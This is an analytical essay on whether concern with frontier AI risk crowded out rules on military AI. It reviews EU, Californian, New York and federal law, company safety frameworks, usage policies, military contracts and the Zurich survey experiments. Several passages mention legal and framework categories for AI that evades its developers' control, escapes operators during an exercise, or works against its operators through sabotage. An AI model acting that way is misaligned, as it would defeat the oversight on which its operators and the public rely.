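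*What do you need to know about the AI Act?*, by the law firm Timelex, attributes the act's exclusion of military uses to its legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU pass laws for its internal market but does not extend to national defence. If that is right, more attention to targeting software would not have brought it into the act. The EU could still have regulated some military AI under its trade powers, which it uses to control exports of goods with both civilian and military uses.

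ECNL, a legal advocacy group based in The Hague, was already proposing amendments to the military exclusion in Article 2 of the EU AI Act in March 2022, before frontier models came along. The exclusion had grown by late 2022, which suggests that talk of frontier risk did not interrupt a reform that was narrowing it.

Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, notes that Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act took its final form in the closing talks between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models in the same talks, in late 2023, and may have traded one for the other. But the Council had by then wanted national security excluded for two years, and its persistence is enough to explain the result.

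The final clause exempts AI systems marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. It applies to private contractors as well as armies. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exempt systems more narrowly, as those "exclusively designed" for such purposes. Under the clause itself, an ordinary commercial product is also exempt to the extent that it is used only for those purposes, even if it was designed for something else.

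The word "exclusively" also limits the EU AI Act's military exemption. Emanuele Gambula, a lawyer quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, says that even brief civilian use of a military system brings it under the act. A police force that borrowed an army's surveillance software would therefore need it to meet civilian standards, and Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX doubts that many such systems would. They may have been trained on classified or biased data, and they will not have gone through the act's safety assessment. The act also exempts national security but not ordinary policing, and the two are hard to separate.

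The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act in July, bans AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. Preoccupation with frontier models evidently does not stop legislators from acting on present harms in general. The omnibus's opening recitals discuss that ban, compliance costs and the detection of bias, but do not mention the military exclusion.

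### Exemptions that predate frontier AI

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It is the first binding international treaty on AI, and it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has no compute threshold. Although the treaty is built around present harms, it leaves out national defence altogether. It also lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security, provided they respect international law. The defence exclusion closely follows the organisation's 1949 founding statute, which put national defence outside its remit.

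Ordinary technology law has the same gap. The EU's 2006 machinery directive excludes machines built for military or police purposes, and its 2016 data-protection regulation does not apply to member states' activities under the common foreign and security policy. Neither law concerns AI catastrophe. States were exempting their armed forces from civilian product and privacy rules long before anyone proposed a compute threshold, so the simplest explanation for the AI Act's military exemption is that its drafters followed the usual practice.

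This account works less well for non-binding documents. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI safety that singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. It does not mention military use, and since no treaty article prevented the signatories from including it, the omission reflects a choice of subject. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of that summit, is about general-purpose AI. Its 2026 edition groups malicious uses under criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, with no heading for military targeting. These omissions fit the scope claim better than the European exclusion does. But governments were discussing military AI at separate talks in 2023, and a declaration that mentioned targeting might have lost some of its signatories.

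### California and New York

State legislatures wrote the first American laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, applies to developers of foundation models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, or pay up to $1 million per violation.

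Everything depends on how the law defines catastrophic risk. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
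- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". Under a separate clause, none of the act applies where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer.

Deleting the federal exclusion would change little for decision-support systems, because the definition describes a different kind of danger. If the US Army used a frontier model to rank suspects for air strikes, the definition would mostly not cover that use even without the exclusion. A campaign that kills thousands of people, twenty at a time, never reaches 50 deaths in one incident. A killing that complies with the law of war is not murder. An officer approves each strike, so there is human oversight,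 although a critic could dispute whether a few seconds of it is meaningful.

The exclusion matters more for autonomous weapons. If a frontier model chose its own targets and killed 60 people in a lawful American strike, the exclusion would be enough to exempt the strike. It would not exempt an unlawful strike. It also would not exempt a strike by a foreign army, because it applies only to the federal government, so a Californian developer selling to another country would have to consider that risk.

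SB 53 also covers models supplied to the military. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which includes the Pentagon. A developer that built a new frontier model for the Pentagon alone would still have to publish a report on it, though it could redact material for national security. The report must list the "generally applicable" restrictions on the model's use. A usage policy fits that description, but terms negotiated with one customer to allow any lawful use probably do not. A developer could therefore publish strict general rules without disclosing that one customer is exempt from them.

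The other route is incident reporting. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and these incidents include loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury. This category is separate from the definition of catastrophic risk, so on a plain reading the federal exclusion does not apply to it. A developer would have to report a model that escaped its operators' control during a military exercise and injured a soldier, unless reporting strictly conflicted with its contract. It would not have to report a strike that an officer approved after the model identified the wrong man. Concern about loss of control therefore extends regulation to a military setting, but only for accidents of that kind.

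The federal exclusion also weakens the law's protection for whistleblowers. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that lawful federal activity can still endanger people, as the atomic tests in Nevada did. SB 53 would protect an employee who assesses safety risks and reports that a developer had broken the law, but not one who reports a danger that arose only from lawful federal use. California's older whistleblower law remains available.

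An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the federal exclusion among the amendments to the bill, so an earlier draft evidently lacked it. This is weak evidence that a focus on frontier risk displaced a military rule, because the bill concerned catastrophic risk both before and after the amendments and never set rules for armed forces. The same amendments removed models below the compute threshold, took away the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covers, and added an exemption for publicly available information. Together they look like ordinary bargaining to narrow a bill. California also had a constitutional reason to be careful, since a state cannot regulate how the federal government fights.

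New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies the $10^{26}$ threshold, the definition of catastrophic risk and the federal exclusion nearly word for word. It gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and the amended one on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White 2026). The two laws should not be counted as separate decisions to leave out the military, because New York took the exclusion over with the rest of the text.

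### A drone's image detector and a commercial model

Compute thresholds leave out much military AI even where no military exemption applies. An attack drone that recognises vehicles needs an image detector, a program that draws boxes around objects in a picture and labels them. YOLO is a popular family of detectors, some small enough to run on a drone's own computer. Ultralytics, which released YOLOv8 in 2023, published enough detail to estimate the training compute of the largest standard version.

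That version performs about 258 billion operations to process one image. Ultralytics trained it on a public set of 118,287 images and went through the set 500 times. Training on an image costs roughly three times as much as processing it, because the program must also work out how to correct its errors. So the total is about

$$3 \times (2.58 \times 10^{11}) \times 118{,}287 \times 500 \approx 4.6 \times 10^{19}$$

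operations. The 2023 order's main threshold, $10^{26}$, is about 2.2 million times higher. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so attracts extra duties, above $10^{25}$, which is still about 220,000 times higher. Even the order's lower threshold for biological models exceeds the detector's total about 2,200 times over. The estimate leaves out failed experiments and any later training on military footage, but if those multiplied the total by a hundred, the detector would remain far below every threshold.

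Lowering the threshold would not help much. California and New York count a model as a frontier model only if its developer trained it on broad data, designed it for general output and made it adaptable to many tasks. A program that finds tanks does not meet this definition, whatever its size. Even without that definition, a threshold low enough to cover the program would also cover a vast number of harmless ones, including programs that count cars or spot diseased crops.

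Suppose a defence contractor builds a commercial language model, trained with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, into software that reads intercepted messages and proposes targets. The model's developer has duties under the frontier laws because the model is large, whoever its customers are. The contractor has none under those laws unless it has trained a frontier model of its own. In the EU, the military exclusion applies to AI *systems*, while the frontier duties apply to *models*, so the developer of a model on general sale is still bound even though the army's targeting system is exempt.

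| Instrument | Image detector on a drone | Commercial model above the threshold | Use of that model in targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order (revoked 2025) | Not covered | Developer had to report to the government | Not covered by the reporting rule |
| EU AI Act | Exempt if use is exclusively military | Developer must assess and reduce systemic risks | Exempt if use is exclusively military |
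| California and New York laws | Not covered | Developer must publish a safety plan and report incidents | Mostly not covered, but a loss of control that injures someone counts as an incident |

A rule covering both programs would have to be based on what they do. The proposal by Khlaaf and colleagues to regulate data could work this way, by restricting data used in AI for listed military functions, including surveillance, command and control, and communications. American arms-export law could be used to impose these restrictions, since it already covers information as well as hardware. The restrictions would apply to a small detector trained on drone footage as well as to a giant language model. Like most of the group's proposals, however, they would not limit use by American forces, and the AI Act shows that a law based on use can exempt armies as easily as one based on compute.

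### Washington's separate track

The reporting duties in the 2023 order did not cover military use, a gap that Khlaaf and colleagues criticize. But the order also required officials to draft a separate memorandum on AI in military and intelligence work, which President Biden signed on 24 October 2024.

The memorandum came with a framework that limited how national security agencies could use AI. It forbade them to remove human control from the steps critical to a president's decision to launch nuclear weapons. It also forbade them to use AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only if they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the result. For other uses, classed as "high-impact", such as tracking people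 in real time by their biometrics for military action, agencies had to assess the risks and test the system first.

The casualty rule applies directly to decision-support software, which the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover. The rule addressed tools like the Israeli method of counting nearby phones to predict how many civilians a strike would harm, although it bound only American agencies. The memorandum also dealt with frontier risks, giving the government's AI Safety Institute a central part in testing companies' most capable models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. An administration that worried about future models thus restricted present military uses, in a process that its own order on frontier AI had started.

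That is a real but limited counter-example to the view that concern about future capabilities must displace concern about present uses. Agencies judged their own compliance, and their chief AI officers could waive some of the requirements. Several of the prohibitions applied only to conduct that was already unlawful. The memorandum's main purpose was to speed up the adoption of AI, and the framework placed looser limits on using software to rank suspects than on casualty estimates. A critic could reasonably argue that officials less preoccupied with biological weapons would have gone further, but this is hard to establish because the government had no comparable list of prohibited AI uses for its security agencies before it began to focus on frontier AI.

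The limits also depended on the president's support. President Trump, who had already revoked the 2023 order, set new policy for the security agencies in his June 2026 memorandum, so the 2024 framework is now a poor guide to what they may do.

### The bills before Congress

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It covers subjects from workforce training to cybersecurity and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. On 23 July, seven weeks after releasing the draft, the two sponsors introduced the part on frontier models separately as the FRONTIER Act. The essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls that fast for Congress on any subject.

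As introduced, the bill required model cards (public descriptions of a model), independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Larger developers had heavier duties. One sponsor, Representative Scott Franklin, praised the bill's focus on a handful of companies. That focus is sensible for regulating the makers of frontier models, but it is poorly suited to covering military software, much of which comes from companies that train nothing near the frontier.

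By December, Trahan had revised the bill and there were two stronger ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would restrict release the most, by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

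Blocking a model could keep it from the Pentagon as well as the public. But a regulator looking for catastrophic capabilities has little reason to block a model because it ranks suspects well, and the Commerce Department does not oversee the armed forces. Congress deals with military AI mainly through the annual defence authorization bill. This division of work is older than frontier AI and would probably have kept targeting out of a Commerce Department bill, whatever harms its sponsors were worried about.

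Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, so legislators cannot yet cite one as a reason to leave military AI alone. Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. If Congress does pass a frontier law, legislators might use it to argue against restricting military AI, and that argument would most likely appear in later committee debates.

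A provision of the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, could apply to military use. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A civilian injured when a model malfunctions during a strike is a third party in the ordinary sense. But American courts have long protected contractors from liability when they build equipment to the government's specifications, and have blocked some lawsuits over combat operations. Unless the final bill overrode those protections, developers would probably be least liable for harm their models cause in war.

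## What companies' safety frameworks and usage policies say about military work

Frontier AI laws mostly do not regulate military use, so the company that sells a model decides much of what an army may do with it, through its usage policy or a contract that overrides the policy. The cover claim is that companies have used their work on catastrophic risk to win tolerance for military sales. If so, we would expect their frontier safety frameworks to have become stricter while their military limits loosened.

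### Dangers that set off a framework

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, covers twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft. All of them rely on capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous ability at which the developer adds safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. One covers models that could significantly help a person with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. A higher one covers models that could replace the few hundred specialists able to design new weapons of this kind. Another covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a global catastrophe. The last covers AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the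 work of large research teams.

This last threshold comes closest to covering military work. Anthropic lists weapons development among the fields where very fast research could upset the balance of power. But it currently tests only for the automation of AI research, which it considers easier to measure and more dangerous, since faster AI research would bring on the other threats too. A model that halved the time needed to design a missile would not cross the threshold as Anthropic now measures it. The sabotage threshold may one day matter for AI inside governments, but it concerns models that work against their operators, so it would not cover an army that used an obedient model to bomb the wrong people.

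The other five companies have similar lists. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined category of misaligned models and automated research. None of the six companies sets a separate threshold for targeting or surveillance.

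A company could defend the omission by saying that thresholds exist to catch what a model makes newly possible. An air force can already find and bomb people, so software that helps it do so faster would not meet a threshold. This defence is weaker for surveillance. States can record far more phone calls than their analysts can listen to, and the shortage of analysts has protected most callers. A model that can process every call removes that protection, much as a model that replaces a rare weapons scientist removes a barrier to building weapons. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons already depends on the scarcity of human expertise, so a company could write a surveillance threshold in the same form.

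Companies do add and remove risks from their safety frameworks. OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, had a category for mass persuasion. In April 2025 the company dropped the category and said it would address persuasion through its usage rules, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). A year later, legislation led OpenAI to include manipulation again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain how its practices fit the new Californian and European rules, has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks and CBRN weapons.

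Other companies made similar changes. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) had thresholds for CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy, and the 2026 version added loss of control and harmful manipulation. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), written to comply with California's law, dealt with malicious use and loss of control. The 2026 version follows the EU AI Act's code of practice, which singles out CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. Companies are therefore taking some of their categories from laws that do not deal with military use, so the frameworks leave it out too. This supports the scope claim, although companies had left targeting out before any of these laws took effect.

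### What customers may do

Companies cover targeting and surveillance in their usage policies rather than their safety frameworks. The latest version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November. It excludes no industry outright, so an arms manufacturer can be a customer if it follows the rules on using the models.

Anthropic's earlier usage policy banned designing weapons and ways to deliver them, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), an entry in an online tracker of company terms. The new version specifies that the ban covers the software and components that make weapons work, and the arming of drones and other autonomous vehicles, as InternetUA reported in *Anthropic заборонила ображати Claude* (2026). Customers may not track people without their consent, whether live or by analysing data already collected. They also may not use Anthropic's Claude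 models to decide whom to investigate, detain or charge, or to build surveillance tools. Fraud monitoring with users' consent, content moderation and journalism remain permitted.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, prompted partly by a year of misuse in weapons development and surveillance. IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the revision, says the company had found several attempts to use Claude to write guidance or control software for weapons. Anthropic was therefore reacting to present harm when it made the rules more explicit.

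The revision also requires a qualified operator to watch any autonomous equipment that Claude controls and that could hurt someone, and to stop it if necessary. The Pentagon's directive counts a weapon as autonomous even when a human supervisor can override it, so without the ban on weapons work, this requirement would still allow supervised autonomous weapons.

Read literally, the surveillance clause would prohibit much of what an intelligence agency does, because the people whose calls an army intercepts have not agreed to it. But Anthropic can adjust the rules for selected government customers if it thinks the contract and the safeguards are strong enough, as IT之家 noted. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies use Claude widely, including for intelligence analysis.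 A reader therefore cannot infer the limits on an army from the published policy, which describes the limits on an ordinary business.

OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, ban the development, purchase and use of weapons, including conventional ones, and require the company's approval for any national security or intelligence use of its services. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, revised in December 2024, forbids tracking people without their consent but has no clause devoted to weapons. The licence for Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download, prohibits military use and espionage, though Meta makes exceptions for chosen governments. xAI's 2025 policy bans work on biological, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction but does not single out conventional arms. Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services restricts the persistent tracking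 of people without their consent.

| Company | Framework | Dangers it covers | Usage rules on weapons and surveillance | Government customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Bans weapons work and tracking without consent | Can adjust the rules by contract |
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025, and legal supplement, May 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-improving AI; supplement adds manipulation and loss of control | Bans weapons work and some biometric surveillance | National-security work needs approval |
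| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1, April 2026 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, misaligned AI and automated research | Bans tracking without consent; no separate weapons clause | Dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 |
| Meta | Version 2, April 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Llama licence bans military use and espionage | Exceptions for the US and some allies |
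| xAI | June 2026 | Malicious use and loss of control (December 2025 version) | Bans weapons of mass destruction | Sells a government version of its models |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy, loss of control, manipulation | Restricts persistent tracking without consent | Sells to armed forces, but not for mass surveillance of civilians |

### Loosening the military limits

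Google set the best-known corporate limit on military AI in 2018, before any company had published a frontier safety framework. In March, Gizmodo revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used image recognition to pick out objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. At the start of June the company told staff it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published AI principles in which it promised not to build weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms. The company said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

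Google made that pledge because its employees objected to a present military use of AI. The pledge had little effect on the Pentagon, because Palantir and other contractors kept working on Maven. Microsoft took the opposite position a few months later, when its president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company would keep selling its best technology to the US military and try to influence the rules from inside.

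OpenAI's policy used to ban "weapons development" and, separately, "military and warfare". On 10 January 2024 it removed the second ban and kept a rule against using its services to develop or use weapons. The Intercept reported the change two days later. OpenAI explained that it wanted universal rules that were easy to remember and apply, and that some national-security work fitted its mission, such as helping the Pentagon's research agency DARPA to secure widely used software. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril on defences against drones. OpenAI evidently thought its remaining weapons ban allowed work on a system for shooting down drones.

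Anthropic loosened its rules by making exceptions. In June 2024 it announced that it would let selected government agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, including exposing covert influence campaigns and giving early warning of military action. The bans on weapons design, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations still applied to those agencies. Anthropic justified the exceptions by saying it could fit the restrictions to an agency's mission and legal powers. The exceptions did not cover targeting, but they allowed surveillance analysis if it was aimed at foreigners.

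In November 2024 Meta allowed US defence and intelligence agencies, and contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, to use Llama. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, argued that American open models should become the world standard ahead of Chinese ones. Three days before Meta's change, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on an early Llama model. Llama's licence banned military use, but Meta could hardly stop the researchers once they had the weights. The ban had mainly restrained American contractors who feared a lawsuit. In September 2025 Meta extended the exception to several European and Asian allies, NATO and EU institutions.

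Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025. James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but rules out no category of product. In 2026 several companies accepted Pentagon terms allowing any lawful use of their AI.

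Companies justified military work by citing competition with China, their missions and the needs of democratic governments. None argued that it could now take on such work because it had catastrophic risk under control. Their public reasons therefore favour a simpler explanation, that the Pentagon became an attractive customer and company leaders came to see military work as legitimate or even as a duty. This is only modest evidence against the cover claim, since a company seeking cover would be unlikely to admit it.

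### Frontier commitments over the same years

The timing seems to give more support to the claim that safety frameworks provide cover for loosening military restrictions. OpenAI published the first version of its framework on 18 December 2023 and removed its ban on military use about three weeks later. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page dates version 2.0 of its framework to 4 February 2025, the same day that Google dropped its pledge. Google announced the new principles in a post about its progress on responsible AI, as one would expect if it were looking for cover.

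If the safety frameworks were meant as cover for the policy changes, they failed. News coverage that day was about weapons, and human-rights groups condemned the change. OpenAI's revision drew attention within two days, although the company had not announced it as a change of military policy. Cover would have required critics to let the matter drop, and they did not in either case. The frameworks may have reassured legislators or investors, who seldom explain their silence.

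Meta's timeline fits the claim poorly, because it opened Llama to the military in November 2024 and published its first frontier framework in February 2025. It had promised to publish one at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, which may have helped its reputation, but a promise alone offers little protection from criticism.

Companies' frontier commitments tightened in some respects but not all. The lists of dangers grew, and some companies made their procedures more demanding. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the company's current framework as more rigorous than the original. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a specialist newsletter's assessment, calls Google's latest version an improvement, with stronger security requirements, but finds that the company still relies on its own judgment and answers to few outsiders.

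Other revisions weakened what a company had promised to do. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection, subject to conditions including publicly acknowledging the change and judging that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. The following month Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, because it thought people were more likely to obtain dangerous help by tricking a model than by stealing it. Anthropic (2026) calls the revision minor in its log of updates.

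Anthropic made a much bigger change on 24 February 2026. Its earlier policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its models acceptably low whatever other developers did. The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not commit the company to doing the second alone. Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says it is better to be honest about such constraints than to keep promises nobody would follow. It also raises the concern that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

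In the same week, Anthropic kept its two limits on military use, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk as a result. ConductAtlas (2026) dates the designation to 27 February. Anthropic thus relaxed its frontier commitments but kept its military limits, the opposite of what the cover claim predicts. One company's decisions in one week cannot refute a claim about an industry, but the claim should fit Anthropic best because it is the company most closely associated with concern about catastrophic risk.

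Anthropic has since tightened its rules in both areas. In October it revised its usage policy, and on 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay in which chief executive Amodei announced the pause, gives cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control as examples of dangers that depend on a developer's precautions. A pause on general release does not by itself stop a company from supplying a government under contract.

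Competition explains the loosening of company rules from 2024 to early 2026 better than the claim that companies used future dangers as cover for military work. Google and Meta cited competition when they relaxed their military rules, and OpenAI and Anthropic cited less careful rivals when they relaxed their frontier safety rules. Competition does not explain why the lists of frontier dangers kept growing throughout this period, which new laws in California and Europe encouraged. No comparable law pushed companies to tighten their military limits, which were left to negotiation between a supplier and its largest potential customer. This difference in regulation would produce something like the pattern in the cover claim even if no company were seeking cover.

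Outsiders also have more to check in companies' frontier safety work than in their usage policies. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model called Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Usage policies have no equivalent procedure for announcing that a company has let a government use its model in ways forbidden to others.

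The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on catastrophic risk, advises one developer to set stronger safeguards for military use of its systems, in the same list as advice about better risk thresholds. This is slight evidence that concern about catastrophic risk and concern about military use support each other. The index is inconsistent, however, since its recommendations for OpenAI cover the company's framework, internal use of models and lobbying positions, but not military work.

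### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The clearest public case of a company enforcing a limit against an army involved Microsoft and had nothing to do with frontier safety. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Many of the recordings were on servers in the Netherlands. Intelligence sources told the reporters that officers had used the recordings to research bombing targets.

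Microsoft had said in May that an earlier review found no evidence that its technology had helped to harm people in Gaza. It then hired an outside law firm to look again. On 25 September, Smith told staff that the new review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled certain subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. Smith justified this by saying that the company does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, a principle he said it had applied worldwide for more than two decades, and that its standard terms of service prohibit such use.

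An ordinary contract term was enough for Microsoft to act, once journalists had reported the facts and employees had protested for months. Smith did not appeal to catastrophic risk, and Microsoft's frontier framework did not apply because no model had crossed a threshold. Recording and storing phone calls does not require a frontier model, although one makes searching a very large archive much easier.

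The restriction was narrow. Microsoft kept its other business with the Israeli military, including cybersecurity, and the Guardian's sources said that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. As with Maven, the customer could look for another supplier, so the decision may have changed only which company stored the calls of the people under surveillance.

Microsoft's inquiry also shows how little one can learn about enforcement from a policy clause. Smith said the company respected its customers' privacy and did not read their content, so the second review relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements and internal messages. Anthropic says a dedicated team enforces its policy through detection and monitoring, which works where the company can see how customers use its models. That is harder on classified networks, where suppliers may know far less about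 how their models are used and the public knows almost nothing. According to Amodei, Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks.

A company's contract with a government can also be stricter or looser than its public policy, and the contract's terms may be secret. If a published policy becomes stricter while a classified contract becomes looser, someone comparing only public documents will get the direction of change wrong.

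Motives are even harder to establish, and the best evidence on them has come from leaks. In 2018 the New York Times published emails in which a senior Google scientist urged colleagues not to mention AI when they announced the Maven contract, because the press would seize on weaponised AI. Other leaked emails showed that Google's sales staff hoped for far more revenue from the project than executives had described to employees. Nobody has published internal messages from December 2023 or February 2025 that discuss a safety framework and a military policy together, which would be strong evidence for the cover claim.

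## Experiments, surveys and counts of attention

Outsiders can rarely see why a company wrote a safety framework, but researchers can test the claim about attention through experiments on ordinary people and counts of searches, grants and research papers.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay in Noema, makes a version of the claim that covers armies, listing mass surveillance and military misuse among the dangers that regulators might neglect. It suggests that this neglect would happen because people take cues from one another about where to direct their attention, so a whole society can end up focused on the same thing.

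### The Zurich experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the most direct test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports their three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They balanced each sample by ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

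Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read five about AI's present harms, the third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not tone.

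The participants then rated AI's effects. The researchers measured 19 outcomes across the three experiments, including belief in conspiracies and willingness to sign a petition, but their article focuses on three. Capability is how likely AI is to cause a harm or be able to cause it. Likelihood is the chance of the harm within ten years, and impact is how much it would matter if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines affected each rating. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

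| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, present harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact, present harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
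| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, present harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made readers more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. Their ratings of present harms mostly rose a little too. But in the May experiment, readers of the extinction headlines thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. That is the only result that looks like distraction, and it narrowly missed the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. It did not recur in June with a larger sample. Half the May participants were British and all the June ones were American, so the effect could still exist only among British readers.

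The June experiment was large enough for its finding of no effect to be informative. An estimate of +0.11 with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4. If the headlines made Americans think present harms mattered less, the drop was probably no more than a fifth of a point out of ten. The June figures for capability and likelihood give similar limits.

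Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes was more cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

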